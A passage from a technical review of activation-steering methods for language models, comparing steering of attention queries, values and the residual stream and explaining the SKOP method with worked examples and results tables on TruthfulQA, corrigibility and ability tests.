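On TruthfulQA, query vectors did better than value vectors when the model chose between a true and a false answer in the prompt, but clearly worse when it had to write its own answer. Torop and colleagues suggest that the query vector helps the model pick out the right answer from the prompt, which it can't do if the answer isn't there.

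Steering values worked better than steering head outputs in every column and in both models. Both methods shift a head's output by a constant, so the difference must come from the vectors or from the choice and number of heads. Torop and colleagues found that examples with and without a behaviour were separated in a larger share of query and value spaces than of head outputs, so the recipe may produce better vectors in those spaces.

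Steering queries and values together did best in most columns, partly because the strength of each can be tuned separately. This helps because queries could be steered about three to eight times as strongly as values before the text broke down. A vector added to the input of the attention layer steers both at the same strength, so the limit for values also applies to queries.

### When attention drains away from the words that matter

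A steered answer can be fluent and still ignore the question. Luo and colleagues gave one model a problem about adding a one-fifth tip to a $15 pizza delivery. A query vector for power-seeking made the model reply that the cost of the pizza was not provided.

Luo and colleagues trace such errors to attention shifting away from important tokens. On ordinary tasks, most heads concentrate on very few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the others the tail. They then added the power-seeking vector to the queries and measured each head's attention at each step of the answer. In 31% of these measurements, the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the total attention, and in 10% they lost at least a quarter.

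Blocking every shift in attention would also remove the steering, because a query vector acts only by shifting attention. Even the partial version described earlier lost most of the steering effect once the removed directions covered 20% of the variance in the keys.

The solution of Luo and colleagues, SKOP, blocks only the shifts from focus tokens to the tail.

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks, such as maths problems and reading comprehension, and record which tokens each head focuses on.
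2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the few directions that account for most of these differences.
3. Remove the part of the query vector that lies along those directions. Do this only in the 20% of heads where the vector disturbs the focus most, and leave the vector unchanged in the others.

Suppose the current query is (1.5, 0). Two focus tokens have the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two tail tokens have (0, 1) and (0, −1). Ignoring √d again, the scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, so the focus tokens get 95% of the attention. The steering vector (−1, 1) changes the scores to 2, 0, 1 and −1, and the focus share drops to 73%.

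The focus and tail keys differ mainly in the horizontal direction, so SKOP removes the horizontal part of the vector, leaving (0, 1). The scores become 4, 2, 1 and −1. The focus tokens still receive 95% of the attention in total, but it is now split 84% and 11% instead of equally. The vector can still steer the model through this change. Preventing every shift in attention would require removing the vertical part too, which would leave no vector at all.

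In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strength that gave the best steering score. They then measured the effect on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and maths. The table's last column gives the average. Llama 3.1 8B again comes first, followed by a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Vector | Corrigibility (1–4) | TruthfulQA, open answers (%) | Ability tests (%) |
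|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 / 1.56 | 46.1 / 67.5 | 59.6 / 57.0 |
| Residual stream | 2.79 / 2.45 | 76.8 / 79.3 | 20.3 / 21.7 |
| Head outputs | 2.60 / 1.87 | 66.8 / 67.6 | 26.4 / 24.6 |
| Queries | 3.22 / 2.66 | 66.1 / 75.7 | 26.6 / 24.8 |
| Queries with SKOP | 3.19 / 2.72 | 65.9 / 74.8 | 55.5 / 50.0 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering and most of the model's abilities. Luo and colleagues report that it reduced the damage by a factor of five to seven, but the averages in the table give a factor of about eight for Llama and about four and a half for Gemma.

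A control experiment on Llama suggests that which directions SKOP removes from a vector matters much more than how much of the vector it removes. The experiment shortened the original vectors in the same heads to the length they have under SKOP. This gave almost the same TruthfulQA score as SKOP (64.5 against 64.1), but the average on the common-sense and maths tests was only 36.4, compared with 62.6 for SKOP.

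Luo and colleagues also applied each of the vector's two parts alone to the riskiest heads. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain on TruthfulQA and 21% of its damage. The part that SKOP discards produced about a fifth of the gain and 63% of the damage.

In a further test on 100 maths problems, the query vector for power-seeking lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. In 11% of its answers, the model wrongly stated that information was missing. With SKOP, accuracy was 70% and 1% of answers contained this error, while the power-seeking score was nearly as high as without it (2.43 compared with 2.50).

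### Queries and the residual stream at the same layer

Query steering has only a small advantage over residual-stream steering before SKOP in the ability tests in the table. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, report a much larger advantage. They trained small models to write a path across a grid with walls, then steered them towards paths that were short, long, or safe, meaning that they kept away from walls.

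The first experiment applied steering of equal nominal strength to the queries and to the residual stream at layer 17. Steering the residual stream changed the activations in later layers by one to two orders of magnitude more than steering the queries did. This comparison is less informative than it looks because a vector added to the residual stream stays there and is counted in the measurement, whereas a query vector never enters the stream directly. The same nominal strength also may not disturb the two sites equally.

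A fairer comparison looks at how each method affects the model's predictions. As steering strength increased, residual-stream steering distorted the next-token probabilities more and more, with little gain in successful paths. Query steering was about as successful with much less distortion.

The path-finding results also let us roughly separate the effect of where the vector is placed from the effect of adapting it to the text. For safe paths in Qwen3 4B, a fixed vector succeeded 4.2% of the time in the residual stream and 14.2% in the queries, a gain of 10 percentage points from changing the site. An adaptive method in the queries reached 15.2%, a further gain of 1 point.

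However, the fixed query vector had another advantage, because Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas built it from the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the queries. In the other two models, moving the vector gained only 0.9 points (Phi-3 Mini) and 3.7 points (Llama 3.1 8B). In Phi, residual-stream steering also produced fewer invalid paths than the adaptive query method, with 36% to 39% depending on the target, compared with 52% to 54%.

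On TruthfulQA, fixed query steering didn't always distort the model less. Distortion in the next table is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the two are identical.

| Method | Qwen: truthful and informative (%) | Qwen: distortion | Llama: truthful and informative (%) | Llama: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.5 | – | 73.7 | – |
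| Fixed vector, head outputs | 67.8 | 0.010 | 74.2 | 0.033 |
| Fixed vector, residual stream | 69.1 | 0.107 | 75.7 | 0.064 |
| Fixed vector, queries | 70.8 | 0.031 | 78.7 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive push, queries | 74.1 | 0.002 | 79.3 | 0.001 |

The fixed query vector distorted the predictions less than half as much as the residual-stream vector did in Qwen, but more than it did in Llama. The adaptive method scored highest in both models and distorted the predictions very little, although in Llama it beat the fixed query vector by only 0.6 points.

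Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas credit the way their method updates the queries. It averages the query activations of example answers into one prototype c_k for each kind of answer. When the model has drafted an answer, the method estimates from the distances to the prototypes how probable it is that the answer's activation z belongs to the target kind. It then moves z in small steps that raise this probability. With squared distances, as in their experiments, each step is proportional to

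c_target − Σ P_k c_k

where P_k is the current probability of kind k. If there are only two prototypes, this simplifies to

(1 − P_target) · (c_target − c_other)

The first factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the activation gets closer to the target, and the second is a difference-in-means vector. With one prototype for true answers and one for false ones, the natural choice for TruthfulQA, the method would always push in the same direction and adapt only its strength. It would hardly push when the activation already resembled a truthful answer, which could explain the low distortion. With three prototypes, as in the path-finding task, the direction can change too.

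### How much of the blame belongs to the site?

The ability tests of Luo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much damage comes from keeping the vector fixed. In Llama, adding the vector to the residual stream lowered scores by 39 points. Moving it to the queries recovered 6 of them, and removing the harmful directions recovered another 29. In Gemma, the vector lowered scores by 35 points, of which the move recovered 3 and the removal 25. All of these vectors stay constant from the first token of the answer to the last, so being fixed can explain at most the 4 to 7 points that remained. Most of the damage came from what the vectors contained, while the site on its own explains only 3 to 6 points.

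The estimate is rough because the methods didn't steer equally well. The residual-stream vectors did better on TruthfulQA and worse on corrigibility. Steering every layer, at the strength that gave the highest steering score, also probably exaggerates the damage from all the simple methods. But a multiple-choice test can also miss damage. When Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream at a single layer in Qwen, scores on MMLU, the test of school and professional knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

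The site still matters indirectly, because the same method produces a different vector at each site. This is the best explanation for the success of the three heads, whose combined effect is a constant vector in the residual stream. It also means that a poor result from a difference-in-means vector at one site is weak evidence of how well the best constant vector could work there.

Besides the damage to a model's abilities, Kang and Kim object that a fixed direction can't keep up as the text grows. The experiments here hardly test that objection. In the closest test, Luo and colleagues used a query vector to make Llama put its answer in quotation marks after a long prompt. The plain vector worked 88.5% of the time with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but only 36.4% of the time with 16,000 tokens. With SKOP, the rate fell only from 84.6% to 71.6%. A better constant vector therefore avoided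 most of the decline, but the answers were short and the instruction never changed.

Luo and colleagues suggest updating the choice of focus tokens during generation. The directions that SKOP removes, and therefore the direction of the push, could then change with the text. Comparing that version with the constant one on long answers would measure how much worse a fixed direction makes them once the avoidable damage is gone.
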